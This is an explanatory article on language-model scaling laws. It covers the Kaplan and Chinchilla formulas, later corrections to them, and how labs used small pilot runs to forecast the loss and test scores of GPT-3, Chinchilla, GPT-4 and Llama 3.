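# Forecasting AI capability from computing power: what scaling laws predict, how they guide investment, and where they fail

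## What a scaling law says, and how it becomes a forecast

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. The best-known ones describe large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. When researchers give such a model more adjustable numbers, more text and more computing power, its error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve.

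The regularity is older than these models. Banko and Brill observed in 2001 that error on a word-choice task fell as a power law as the training data grew, according to *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025). Its present importance dates from January 2020, when *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported the same kind of curve for language models, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). AI companies now use such curves to decide how large to make their models and budgets. Investors and governments also rely on them, usually second-hand.

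### Tokens, parameters and loss

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Kaplan and colleagues used 16.2 billion words of web pages, which their software split into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. At every point in a text, their model had to divide probability among the 50,257 different tokens in its vocabulary.

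The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model that turn the preceding text into those probabilities. The number of parameters, written N, is the model's size. The parameters start out more or less random, so the first predictions are worthless. Pretraining, the first and general stage of training, improves them. The model is run over a large body of text, and at each position the training software compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The number of tokens processed is written D.

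All of this costs arithmetic. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and training compute, C, is the total over the whole run. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it with a simple count. Passing one token through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again. Two plus four makes six, and so

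C ≈ 6ND

The shortcut leaves out a small part of the computation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, with totals from 1 per cent below to 10 per cent above the shortcut's.

The error that the curve tracks has a precise definition, and one short sentence is enough to show it. Take "The dog chased the cat", treat each word as one token, and give the model the first word for free. Suppose it then assigns these probabilities to the words that actually follow:

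| Next word | Probability the model gave it | Penalty (minus the natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| chased | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| cat | 0.25 | 1.39 |

A word to which the model gave probability 1 would cost nothing, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss is the average penalty, here 2.25. In symbols, as Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, writes it for a text of n tokens,

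L = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | all tokens before it)

Loss is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm instead of the base-2 logarithm. If more training raised the probability of "cat" from 0.25 to 0.50, the loss on this sentence would drop to 2.07. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8, the natural logarithm of that number. In practice, researchers average the loss over a large amount of text that the model did not train on. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for this.

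Loss figures from different laboratories are not directly comparable, because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others and a vocabulary with longer tokens leaves more to guess at each step. Kaplan and colleagues therefore warned that the scale constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning.

### A straight line above a floor

No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that after "The dog chased the", writers continue with "cat" half the time, "ball" a quarter of the time and "car" a quarter of the time. A perfect predictor would assign exactly those probabilities and still have an average loss of 1.04 nats. A cruder model that gave each word a probability of one third would have an average loss of 1.10 nats, and training could reduce that by at most 0.06.

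*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states this as an exact identity, in which the loss equals the entropy of the text (the 1.04 in the example) plus a measure of the distance between the true probabilities and the model's. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) stresses that the entropy is a property of the data, not of the model. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) called the entropy the irreducible loss and the distance the reducible loss.

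The reducible part follows a power law, which has the form y = a/x^k. Multiplying x by ten always divides y by the same factor, 10^k, wherever on the curve one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − k log x, the equation of a straight line with slope −k. A power law therefore appears as a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplications.

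The total loss does not follow a straight line on a log-log plot, because it is a power law plus a constant, the irreducible loss. As the power-law part shrinks, the constant makes up more of the total and the curve flattens. Subtracting the constant recovers the straight line. Henighan and colleagues did this for models of images, video and mathematical problems, and the points fell close to straight lines. For language they plotted only the full loss, because they could not meaningfully estimate the irreducible loss from even the largest language models of 2020. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier fitted language loss with a power law and no constant. In their fit, each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, but they noted that the curve would have to flatten before it reached zero.

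The floor is an estimate, like everything else in the formula. Researchers infer it from how the curve bends, and an error in the floor also changes the slope of the line left after subtracting it. The line is straight only over a limited range. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe three regimes as the data grow: a plateau where the model has too few examples to do better than a best guess, then the power law, then the approach to the floor. A single exponent describes only the power-law regime, and only for the family of models that produced the measurements. Different data or a different training method can change both the floor and the slope.

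The reason text yields a power law is less settled. One explanation is that language has a few very common patterns and a long tail of rare ones. If the pattern of rank r, counting from the most common, appears with a frequency proportional to 1/r^a, then D tokens of training text include roughly the patterns expected to appear at least once, which are those ranked up to about D^(1/a). The model still makes errors on the rarer patterns. If each of these adds an error proportional to 1/r^b, with b greater than 1, their total is proportional to 1/D^((b−1)/a), which is a power law in D.

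Zhao and Ren derive this result under the simplifying assumption that one sighting is enough to learn a pattern, and *Effective Frontiers* (2026) builds a more general account on the same long tail. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, looks for part of the explanation inside the model. The model has to represent far more features than its internal width has room for, so the representations interfere with one another, and the interference shrinks as the model gets wider. The two accounts can both be true, since one concerns the data and the other the model. But researchers observed the curve first and explained it afterwards. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a scaling law may summarise what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism. A summary does not show where it stops being accurate, which matters to anyone who extends the line beyond the measurements.

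### The formula, and ten times the compute

The version of the law in most common use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their final losses to one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, where A sets how large the penalty is and α sets how fast it shrinks as parameters are added. B/D^β is the corresponding penalty for limited training data, with B and β in the same roles. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later re-examined them.

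The formula adds the two penalties, so a larger model reduces only the parameter term and more text reduces only the data term. By this formula, a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens cannot get below a loss of 1.85 however large it is, and a model of 70 billion parameters cannot get below 1.77 however much text it is trained on. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must therefore divide it between model size and training text, and the division that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The usual rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, follows from their work. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of its model may prefer to train a smaller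 one on more text, since a smaller model costs less to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The training data amounted to about a trillion words, at Kaplan's ratio of tokens to words. Training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, by the rule C ≈ 6ND. A machine performing 10^15 operations per second would need more than 18 years to do this, and a thousand such machines would need about a week.

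Putting these numbers into the formula gives a parameter term of 0.083, a data term of 0.163 and a loss of about 1.94. With ten times the compute, an even split multiplies parameters and tokens each by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The table extends the calculation to a hundred times the compute.

| Training compute | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
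| 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Ten times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 |
| A hundred times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

Increasing compute tenfold lowers the loss from about 1.94 to about 1.86, or roughly 4 per cent. The reducible part of the loss, which is the sum of the two penalties, falls from 0.247 to 0.175, or roughly 29 per cent. A second tenfold increase removes about 29 per cent of the remaining reducible loss, but that is only 0.051 nats, compared with 0.072 for the first. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about a hundred times the compute.

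The even split is for convenience. Taken literally, the published constants would shift more of the budget towards data, though the effect on the loss is small. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post, rewrites the formula in terms of compute alone, which gives 1.93 and 1.86 for the first two rows.

Both percentages are correct, and people who argue about scaling tend to cite the one that supports their case. We can learn little from either alone about what the larger model can do. Converting the loss back into probabilities may help. At a loss of 1.94, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14.4 per cent, taking the geometric average over the text. At 1.86 the figure is 15.5 per cent, and a perfect predictor would reach 18.5. The larger model's gain is small for a single token but compounds over a passage, so a typical paragraph of a hundred tokens is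 about 1,300 times as probable under the larger model as under the smaller one.

Henighan and colleagues gave another reason not to dismiss small gains near the floor. When they retrained their image models to classify pictures, classification kept improving with model size even where the original loss had nearly levelled off. They inferred that the last fraction of a nat can contain much of the meaningful information in the data. Their evidence came from images and doesn't establish whether the same is true of language.

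### Estimating a gain before paying for it

A return of 4 per cent on ten times the compute is small, but it is useful because it is regular. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that a laboratory can typically afford to train its largest model only once, so it has to choose the size of the model and the amount of data in advance. To make these choices with a scaling law, developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and use the curve to choose the settings for the large one. Li and colleagues describe how heavily developers now rely on this method for crucial training decisions.

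The forecast itself is a short calculation. Zhao and Ren write it as

predicted L = E + A × C^−α

where C is now the compute of the planned run, and the small runs supply all three constants. (A and α here belong to a curve in compute alone and differ from the constants above.) They recommend holding some of the pilot runs back from the fit, to see whether the curve predicts them, before anyone commits the larger budget.

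A small error in the exponent matters more the further the forecast extends. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the forecast of the reducible loss is off by about 2 per cent at ten times the compute of the largest pilot run, 7 per cent at a thousand times and 15 per cent at a million times. Uncertainty about the floor adds to this. Such errors are tolerable when deciding whether to build a model ten times larger, but less so when extrapolating to the end of the decade. Hoffmann and colleagues were also extrapolating. The models behind their formula had at most about 16 billion parameters, and they had only two comparable large-scale runs to check it against. The lower rows of the table above extrapolate even further.

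Outsiders can do a rough version of the same calculation. Someone who knows how many chips a company has bought and how long it plans to run them can estimate the compute of its next model, and therefore the likely improvement in loss, months before the model exists. Few other kinds of research and development offer investors or governments a comparable forecast. However, outsiders don't have the laboratory's own constants, so they have to use published ones that researchers fitted to other models and other text.

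The scaling curve reflects an older observation. In March 2019, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research was that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (Sutton 2019, *The Bitter Lesson*). He attributed this to the steadily falling cost of computation. In his account, researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, so they build human knowledge into their programs to get more out of it. Within a few years, much more computing power becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes theirs. In chess and Go, for example, programs that relied on large-scale search and learning beat programs built around experts' understanding of the game. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers would have preferred their own insight to matter more.

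Sutton argues that AI systems improve with more computation, but he does not estimate how much better a system will become with ten times as much. Kaplan and Hoffmann did so for one measure, the loss. Sutton also describes computation as growing because it gets cheaper, so researchers only have to be ready to use it. A company that wants ten times the computation next year has to pay for most of the increase, because prices do not fall that fast.

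### From money to value

A forecast meant to justify spending needs four steps: money buys compute, compute lowers loss, lower loss improves task performance (how well the model does on tests or in real work), and better performance brings revenue or strategic advantage. The classical scaling law covers only the step from compute to loss.

A laboratory that spends ten times as much on its next model as on its last may not get ten times the compute. That depends on the price and supply of chips, on electricity and on construction, none of which appears in the formula. If the laboratory does get ten times the compute, and can find enough text of the same kind, the formula predicts the new loss to within a few hundredths of a nat, but not what the model will be able to do. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* describes scaling laws as a regression of test loss on computing resources,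 and adds that even when the extrapolation succeeds, it is unclear how the signal translates into the system's behaviour. A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 might mean that the model can suddenly do a new kind of work, or only that it guesses place names a little better. Turning a predicted loss into a predicted test score takes further measurements and assumptions.

Commercial value is even further removed from what a scaling law predicts. A model can improve on every test and still not be worth ten times the money to its customers, or rivals may offer something as good for less. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* describes a task whose right answer depends partly on someone's subjective judgement, which puts a floor under the error rate that no amount of scaling can remove. If a firm needs an error rate below that floor, the sensible course is to redefine the task and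 leave the subjective part to a person.

A laboratory can also improve task performance without lowering the loss in the formula above. After pretraining, it can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training software adjusts it according to its success. It can also let the finished model use more compute on each answer. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) keeps mostly to pretraining for this reason, remarking that reinforcement learning "changes the game yet again". Better training methods complicate forecasts further because they lower the loss that a given amount of compute can reach, so a curve based on last year's methods will predict too high a loss.

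A scaling forecast can therefore fail even when the scaling law holds. The loss may exactly match the prediction from the pilot runs while the product still disappoints, or the capability may appear when predicted but through a method the curve did not cover. In each of the eight cases that follow, someone acted on the curve, and the outcome depended on which of the four steps held.

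## GPT-3 and Chinchilla: the first large models sized by a scaling law

Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI used a scaling law to choose the size of its large language model GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, and Google's laboratory DeepMind used one to choose the size of Chinchilla. Both had to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and text. OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of any increase in compute should go to parameters. DeepMind's researchers concluded that parameters and text should grow equally, and their answer has held up better.

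### The advice to build larger models

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted a separate power law for each resource, valid when the others are plentiful. The loss fell as N^−0.076 with parameters, D^−0.095 with training tokens and C^−0.050 with compute, so ten times the compute, divided well between model size and data, lowered it by about 11 per cent. Hoffmann's later formula, which includes a minimum loss that more compute can't reduce, gives about 4 per cent at Chinchilla's scale. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

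"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" fitted the loss to model size and the number of training updates, then calculated which size gave the lowest loss for each compute budget C. The best size grew as C^0.73, which left the number of training tokens to grow as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. With a thousand times the compute, the factors are 155 and 6.5.

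Most of the extra compute goes to model size because the penalty for a small model shrinks more slowly than the penalty for limited data, so size must grow faster to keep the two in balance. Kaplan and colleagues wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data." *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that this looks odd at first, because the exponent for data is larger than the one for size, so doubling the text lowers the loss more than doubling the parameters.

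"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also identified a contradiction in its equations. If training text grew as slowly with compute as the paper recommended, then at some budget the loss predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss possible with that much text. The paper estimated that this would happen at roughly 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP and a trillion parameters, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and conjectured that a model of that size might have extracted all the reliable information in language. It described this point as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, OpenAI reported GPT-3, which had used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a third of the estimated compute.

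### GPT-3 and the extrapolated line

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's report on the model, cites Kaplan's analysis as the reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". A 3-billion-parameter version used about as much compute as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model roughly a tenth of its size. Even so, GPT-3 was smaller than Kaplan's analysis recommended. For GPT-3's compute, Kaplan's published constants give a best size of between 300 and 500 billion parameters, depending on how one corrects for the number of tokens in each update.

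OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million parameters upwards, and added six tiny models to the chart. As forecast, the loss continued to follow a power law in compute for two more orders of magnitude, with only small deviations. Performance on most tasks also improved fairly smoothly with size, though GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading and inference.

However, OpenAI trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, so none of them showed how well a smaller model would perform with GPT-3's compute and more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, that compute would have been enough to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

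Other developers followed GPT-3 in training very large models on roughly 300 billion tokens. AI21's Jurassic-1 had 178 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on Gopher, plotted loss against model size. Models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay close to a straight line, but Gopher was noticeably off it, and on some kinds of text far off. DeepMind suggested that either Gopher was under-trained or the power law stops holding at that scale.

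### Three estimates and a test

Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, settled on under-training. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes, from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, for four different lengths each. At 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss. The best size grew as C^0.50, and so did the number of tokens.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each, giving the smaller ones more text so that every run cost the same. Plotted against size, the losses formed a valley. Models on one side were too small, and models on the other had seen too little text. The bottom of the valley moved as C^0.49.
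- They fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the final losses and solved it for the best split. Size grew as C^0.46 and tokens as C^0.54.

All three estimates are far from Kaplan's 0.73. When repeated on other data, the valley method gave 0.50 for a different collection of web text and 0.53 for computer code. Equal growth also nearly removes the contradiction in Kaplan's equations. If tokens grow as C^0.5, the lowest loss achievable with that much text falls as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the C^−0.050 predicted from compute.

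The estimated best model size for Gopher's compute budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind built Chinchilla at the upper end of that range and compared it with Gopher on the same tests.

| Test | Gopher (280 billion) | Chinchilla (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
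| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, among them college mathematics and formal logic. Its average beat the 63.4 per cent that 73 forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's release. Because it had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it needed far less computing power to run.

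The formula accounts for the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla. It adds 0.05 nats to Gopher's loss for limited size and 0.25 for limited training text, compared with 0.08 and 0.16 for Chinchilla. Having four times as many parameters therefore lowered Gopher's loss by only 0.03 nats relative to Chinchilla's, while having less text raised it by 0.09.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because DeepMind had also changed the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), the mix of text and, slightly, the vocabulary. In a smaller experiment the new optimiser improved results by itself, so some of the improvement may not be due to the split. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that four times as much training text is more likely to include passages from the tests, so they gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench than to measures of text prediction.

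### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for all their models, so short runs ended with the rate still high and the loss worse than it needed to be.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) report in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that this explanation, the only one published until then, was mostly wrong. They reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed one thing at a time. On a large collection of web pages, the exponent for the best model size fell as follows.

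| Change, added to those above it | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, and drop the schedule | 0.50 |

(Kaplan's figure was 0.88 before a correction lowered it to 0.73.) The schedule accounts for only 0.03 of the drop, and the exponent in the last row matches Hoffmann's without it.

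The final layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted compute, which understated the total by about 10 per cent for Porian's larger models and about 90 per cent for the smallest.

The warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. In Kaplan's experiments, it lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, for models of every size. Many small models would have done best on less text than that, but they had to keep training to finish the warm-up. This overstated how much text small models needed, which made the need for text seem to grow slowly with compute. Using half a million tokens per update caused a similar problem, because it left compute-optimal small models with only a few hundred updates.

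When Porian and colleagues corrected these faults, the loss fell considerably at small scales and only marginally at larger ones. The faults had therefore misplaced the lower end of Kaplan's line, which made it too steep.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, mainly by simulation. It focuses on the embedding, a table that converts each token into numbers the network can process, which Kaplan and colleagues also left out of model size. The paper's formula gives about 430,000 embedding parameters for a model that they counted as having 768 parameters. The embedding is as large as the rest of the model at 10 million counted parameters, but adds less than 4 per cent at 1.5 billion. As models grow, the count without the embedding therefore rises proportionally faster than the true size. The study simulated 20 models of Kaplan's sizes with Hoffmann's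 formula, removed the embeddings from the count and fitted a new exponent, which was close to 0.73.

The two explanations differ on how much of the error came from counting. In the simulation, the counting method and the models' small size are enough to produce Kaplan's exponent, whereas Porian and colleagues found that counting the final layer closed less than half the gap. In both explanations, the error came from extrapolating from very small models.

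### Errors in Chinchilla's own constants

Hoffmann's formula also gave a higher estimate of the training text needed for a given model size than the paper's other two methods. For a model of 67 billion parameters, the estimate was 4.1 trillion tokens, compared with 1.5 trillion from the first method. Chinchilla, which is about that size, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly a third of the formula's estimate.

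Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues partially reconstructed the data and refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Their version fits the data better and agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods. Understanding Data's *Scaling laws* lists the new constants:

| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Refit | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

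The rule of equal growth still holds, since the new constants make the best model size grow as C^0.51, but the forecasts change more. With the higher floor, raising Chinchilla's compute tenfold would lower the loss by about 0.05 nats, compared with 0.07 under the original constants. A company that used the 2022 formula to justify a larger model would have overestimated the improvement by nearly half.

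The published margin of error was also far too small. Hoffmann and colleagues had refitted the formula to random samples of their runs and reported that the exponent for size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data points from the original chart and repeated the procedure. This gave a central estimate of 0.50 and an interval about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the published width. The study suggests that the narrow interval came from a common shortcut, because it reappears if each refit starts from the finished answer instead of from scratch. The original researchers have acknowledged that their interval was too narrow.

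Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that combines features of both laws. It reports that, on one full collection of training runs, the new formula had about a third of the error of Hoffmann's when extrapolating to larger models, but was hardly more accurate on the most distant points.

### Training past the optimum on purpose

Many companies now train smaller models on more text than is compute-optimal, because they are cheaper to run. To get the same loss with fewer parameters, a developer has to work out how much extra text will offset the increase in loss from the smaller size.

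de Vries, in *Go smol or go home*, worked this out from Hoffmann's original constants, and the blog Educating Silicon repeated the calculation with the refitted ones. The percentages are the same for every compute budget.

| Size, as a share of the compute-optimal size | Extra training compute (original constants) | Extra training compute (refit) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 26% |
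| 30% | about 100% | 166% |
| 25% | 188% | 362% |

Halving the model's size therefore takes about 20 per cent more training compute and about 2.4 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had found much the same with their own equations: a model 0.6 times the best size needed 20 per cent more compute. They noted that this could be worthwhile because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

For Chinchilla, we can estimate how much use it would take for a half-size model to make up for its extra training compute. The extra 20 per cent of 6ND is 1.2ND FLOP. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the smaller model saves N FLOP on every token it processes. The savings match the extra training compute after 1.2 times the number of tokens in the compute-optimal training set, or about 1.7 trillion tokens. Ten million people using 1,000 tokens a day each would reach that total in less than six months. This estimate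 assumes that a FLOP costs the same in training and in use, which is only roughly true.

Companies have trained models that are much less than half the compute-optimal size. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 200 tokens per parameter, ten times Chinchilla's ratio. Educating Silicon estimates that the model has 27 per cent as many parameters as a compute-optimal model with the same loss, and took about three times as much compute to train. Microsoft used about 870 tokens per parameter for Phi-3, which it designed to fit on a phone.

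The savings eventually end, because more text cannot fully make up for a model's small size. Under the refitted formula, a model at 15 per cent of the optimal size needs almost 600,000 times the compute. The forecasts also become less reliable well before that point. De Vries notes that Hoffmann and colleagues did not fit their formula to small models with very long training, and that two models with the same loss may still differ in what they can do. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested formulas fitted to pilot runs that all shared one ratio of tokens to parameters. For models at other ratios, Hoffmann's formula explained 78 per cent of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan's 50 per cent. A company that plans to train a model far past the optimum therefore needs pilot runs that are also trained far past it.

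### A good forecast with a bad spending rule

GPT-3's loss was close to what Kaplan's work predicted, even though the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data was wrong. A laboratory that always splits its compute in the same slightly wrong way still gets a lower loss each time its budget grows, and its results still form a smooth curve. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that, for a fixed amount of compute, the loss changes little near the best split. By their original formula, GPT-3 would have a loss of 2.00, and a model with 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about the same compute, would have a loss of 1.96.

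Such a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. A compute-optimal model could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of Chinchilla's compute according to the original constants, or a little under half according to the refitted ones. Either way, more than half of the compute DeepMind used to train Gopher was unnecessary for reaching that loss.

A direct test of the rule would have taken little compute. Hoffmann and colleagues ran one with a budget of 10^21 FLOP per model, for which the optimal size was 4.68 billion parameters by Kaplan's law and 2.86 billion by their own. They trained one model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The two runs together used about a third of one per cent of Gopher's training compute. Extending the curve to larger models could not have exposed the mistake, because every new model followed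 the same rule and none showed what happened when the same compute was divided differently between model size and training data.

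## GPT-4 and Llama 3: predicting a large model's scores from small ones

OpenAI in 2023 and Meta in 2024 each published a forecast of their largest language model's test score, based on the results of much smaller models. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, and Meta forecast how many school science questions Llama 3 would answer correctly. Both companies reported that the actual score came close to the forecast.

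These forecasts went further than the scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann, which predict only the loss. Other researchers have since found that test scores change with scale much less regularly than the loss does, so the two forecasts succeeded partly because of the tests chosen.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company developed training methods that work the same way at small and large scale, so that it could use small runs to predict the results of the large one. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, and gave the compute of the smaller models only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

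To predict GPT-4's loss, OpenAI fitted a power law in compute, plus a constant for the irreducible loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results, and tested the prediction on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. It reported "high accuracy" but gave no figure for the error.

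The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of problems in which the model has to write a short function in the programming language Python. The pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^−k

where α and k are positive constants. The logarithm makes slow progress on hard problems visible. An improvement from 1 to 2 per cent on a problem counts as much as one from 50 to 100 per cent, although it hardly changes the ordinary score. The two measures can differ a lot. If a model solves one problem in 90 per cent of attempts and another in 10 per cent, its average pass rate is 50 per cent, but its average log pass rate corresponds to 30 per cent.

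OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts, because zero has no logarithm. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by the smaller models' performance on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The published chart covers only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says the other five forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. GPT-4 solved 67 per cent of all HumanEval problems, compared with 48 per cent for its predecessor GPT-3.5, but OpenAI published no forecast of that total. The method could not cover problems that the small models never solved, where a forecast would have been most informative.

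OpenAI also reported a test, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. In this test, models read about a bet and its outcome, then judge whether taking the bet was the right decision, which depends on the odds and not on the outcome. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

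### Meta's two-stage forecast for Llama 3

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company first trained pilot models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP each. It extrapolated from their results to choose the size of the large model, much as DeepMind had done for Chinchilla, and got 402 billion parameters.

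Meta then used the pilot models to forecast the large model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions at school level. It did this in two stages:

- It measured each pilot model's loss on the correct answers. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this loss followed a straight line, which Meta extended to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.
- It fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, from that loss to the percentage of questions answered correctly. For this curve Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the pilot runs.

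An invented example shows why the second stage needed larger models. Suppose each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent, and a model with loss L has an accuracy of 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(10(L − 0.8))).

| Loss on the correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 25.2% |
| 1.2 | 26.3% |
| 1.0 | 33.9% |
| 0.8 | 62.5% |
| 0.6 | 91.1% |
| 0.4 | 98.7% |

If loss is linear in the logarithm of compute, each row requires the same multiple of the compute in the row above. The first increase in compute adds about 1 point to the score, and the third adds 29. A developer whose pilot models all fell in the top two rows would see the loss improving but could not tell where the steep part of the curve begins. The largest Llama 2 model used about a fiftieth of Llama 3's compute, so it could help locate the curve, but it was an imperfect guide because Meta had trained Llama 2 on a different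 mix of text with a different vocabulary.

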